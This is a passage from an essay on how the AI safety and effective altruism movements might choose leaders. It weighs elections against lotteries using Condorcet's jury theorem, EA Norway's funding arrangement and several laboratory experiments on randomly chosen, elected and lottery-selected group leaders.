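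Other readers doubted that fees would cover more than a modest part of the Centre's budget, and thought large donors would still decide which programmes survived. One reader objected that elections would make effective altruism more centralised, because an elected Centre would have a better claim to lead. Plant replied that the Centre already had much of that role and lacked only legitimacy. Another reader pointed out that the Centre exists to benefit the world, whereas a professional association exists to serve its members, so the Centre's members might not be the right people to control it. That objection applies even more to AI safety, whose intended beneficiaries include everyone who could die in a catastrophe.

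There is little sign of strong demand for elections. Michel summarised 36 responses to a 2023 survey of effective altruists, and the suggestion to elect some leaders came up twice. The survey got little publicity and its respondents weren't representative, so this doesn't show much either way.

Nobody seems to have tried to elect a leader for AI safety or for effective altruism as a whole. The closest example is EA Norway, a national society whose members pay fees and vote. A former director recalled that between 2018 and 2021 the fees covered little more than the cost of the general assembly. Most of its money came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the board raised money for the director's salary from private donors. If EA Norway disagreed with the Centre's conditions, it could return the rest of the grant and still have an employee. It never had to. A strategy owner for AI safety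 could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply, since having one salary funded by small donors would provide some independence even if Coefficient paid for everything else.

### When a majority is likely to be right

Elections can make a leader more legitimate, but people also defend them because a group may judge better than one person. The usual argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 11 people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right 60% of the time, and they judge independently. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so its chance of being right is

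P(6) + P(7) + … + P(11), where P(k) = C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 11. The chance that a majority of the 11 is right is the total, about 75%. With 101 such voters, it rises to about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

Shared sources remove much of this benefit. Suppose four of the 11 voters take their opinion from one blog, four from a second and three from a third, and each blog is right 60% of the time. Any two blogs that agree determine the majority, so the 11 voters do no better than three independent voters, whose majority is right about 65% of the time. If five voters follow one blog and the other six think for themselves, the majority is right 62% of the time. If six voters follow the same blog, they are a majority on their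 own, so the group is right only as often as the blog is.

A single adviser who is right 70% of the time would do worse than 11 independent voters but better than the 11 who read three blogs. Many people in AI safety share sources too, but organisers could preserve some independence by asking for written judgements before discussion, or by drawing voters from different parts of the field.

The theorem, like the models of the unilateralist's curse, applies only when a question has a correct answer. It is therefore better suited to judging whether a candidate can manage a budget than whether the leader should support a pause.

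### Experiments with different kinds of leader

Studies comparing leaders chosen in different ways have produced results that seem to conflict. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam and colleagues (1998) gave small groups a survival task, in which a group typically imagines being stranded and decides which items would be most useful. In the first experiment, with 188 Australian undergraduates, some groups got a random leader, some chose their own, and some were led by whoever scored highest on a leadership questionnaire.

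The groups with randomly chosen leaders did best, although their members thought they were less effective. In a second experiment, groups with randomly chosen leaders also did better than groups with no leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision. A third experiment confirmed that people who didn't know the results expected different ones. The researchers suggested that leaders who believe they have earned the job may assert their superiority and weaken members' sense of being on the same side.

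*Legitimacy, Communication, and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2015) found that elected leaders did better than randomly chosen ones. Their groups had to escape from a situation in which everybody was doing too little. This is difficult because a member who works harder loses points unless the others do too. For example, suppose each member loses 5 points for every hour they work and earns 6 points for every hour worked by whoever works least. If everyone works 40 hours, each gains 40 points. If one person does nothing, anyone who worked 40 hours loses 200.

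Letting leaders send messages to their groups had a greater effect than increasing the financial incentives. Elected leaders improved their groups' results significantly more than randomly chosen leaders did, because they sent more messages relevant to the task. Nearly all groups with both an elected leader and higher incentives reached the best outcome.

Hamman, Weber and Woon studied a different use of elections in 2011. Group members could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone, but each person would earn more by letting others pay. Groups contributed much more when they elected a delegate to set everyone's contributions than when members set their own. Voters tended to choose delegates who would make everyone contribute, including the delegate. This result supports electing a leader who can enforce decisions, but a leader of AI safety mostly couldn't.

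Berger and colleagues tested whether lotteries restrain overconfident leaders. According to Equality by Lot's *Are there measurable benefits in using a lottery to select leaders?* (2020), each group was led by the top scorer on a general knowledge test, someone drawn at random from the top three scorers, or someone drawn at random from the whole group. The second method copied the University of Basel's historical practice of drawing lots among three candidates. Overconfident leaders chosen partly by lot were less likely to misuse their power than those chosen by test score alone, and they made better decisions for the rest of the group.

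| Experiment | What the group needed | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Haslam and colleagues | To combine members' knowledge | Random leaders, compared with chosen ones |
| Brandts and colleagues | Confidence that others would act | Elected leaders, compared with random ones |
| Hamman and colleagues | To stop members from leaving the cost to others | An elected delegate, compared with individual decisions |
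| Berger and colleagues | A leader who wouldn't abuse power | A lottery among the best candidates, when leaders were overconfident |

The results conflict largely because the tasks differed. In a survival exercise, each member may know something useful, and a leader with too much authority can stop the others from saying it. In the turnaround game, everyone already knows what the group should do and only needs to believe that the others will do it, so it helps if they all pay attention to the same person. Berger's experiment was about how leaders use power, and random selection may remind them that they could easily have been followers.

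In a 1965 experiment, Goldman and Fraas found that groups did best when the leader was chosen for skill at the group's task, and next best when the group elected the leader. This fits the expectation that skill matters in jobs where the leader does much of the difficult work.

If these results carry over to AI safety, different jobs call for different procedures. A randomly chosen chair might be best for a meeting that compares research plans, since the members need to hear objections. An elected coordinator would be more useful for getting ten groups to call legislators on the same day. A shortlist followed by a lottery might be worth trying for choosing somebody to manage a large grant budget.

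Relying on self-nomination, as Debian does, may be risky. In a more recent experiment that repeatedly moved managers between teams, people who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their social skills. A nominating committee could approach people who hadn't applied.

The laboratory groups differ from a movement in ways that probably matter more than the method of choosing a leader. They are small and usually consist of strangers, often students, who work together for an hour or two. In an earlier experiment, Weber and other colleagues had a leader read out an appeal for everyone to coordinate. The appeal worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. Participants tended to credit or blame the leader for results that depended mostly on group size, which is a reason to be careful with reputation surveys.

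Participants in a laboratory also share a goal, because the experimenter decides what earns money, but AI safety's two main camps do not share one. A student who dislikes the group's leader can only ignore them until the session ends, whereas a campaign group can leave and take its members and donors with it, as Alice Paul's did.
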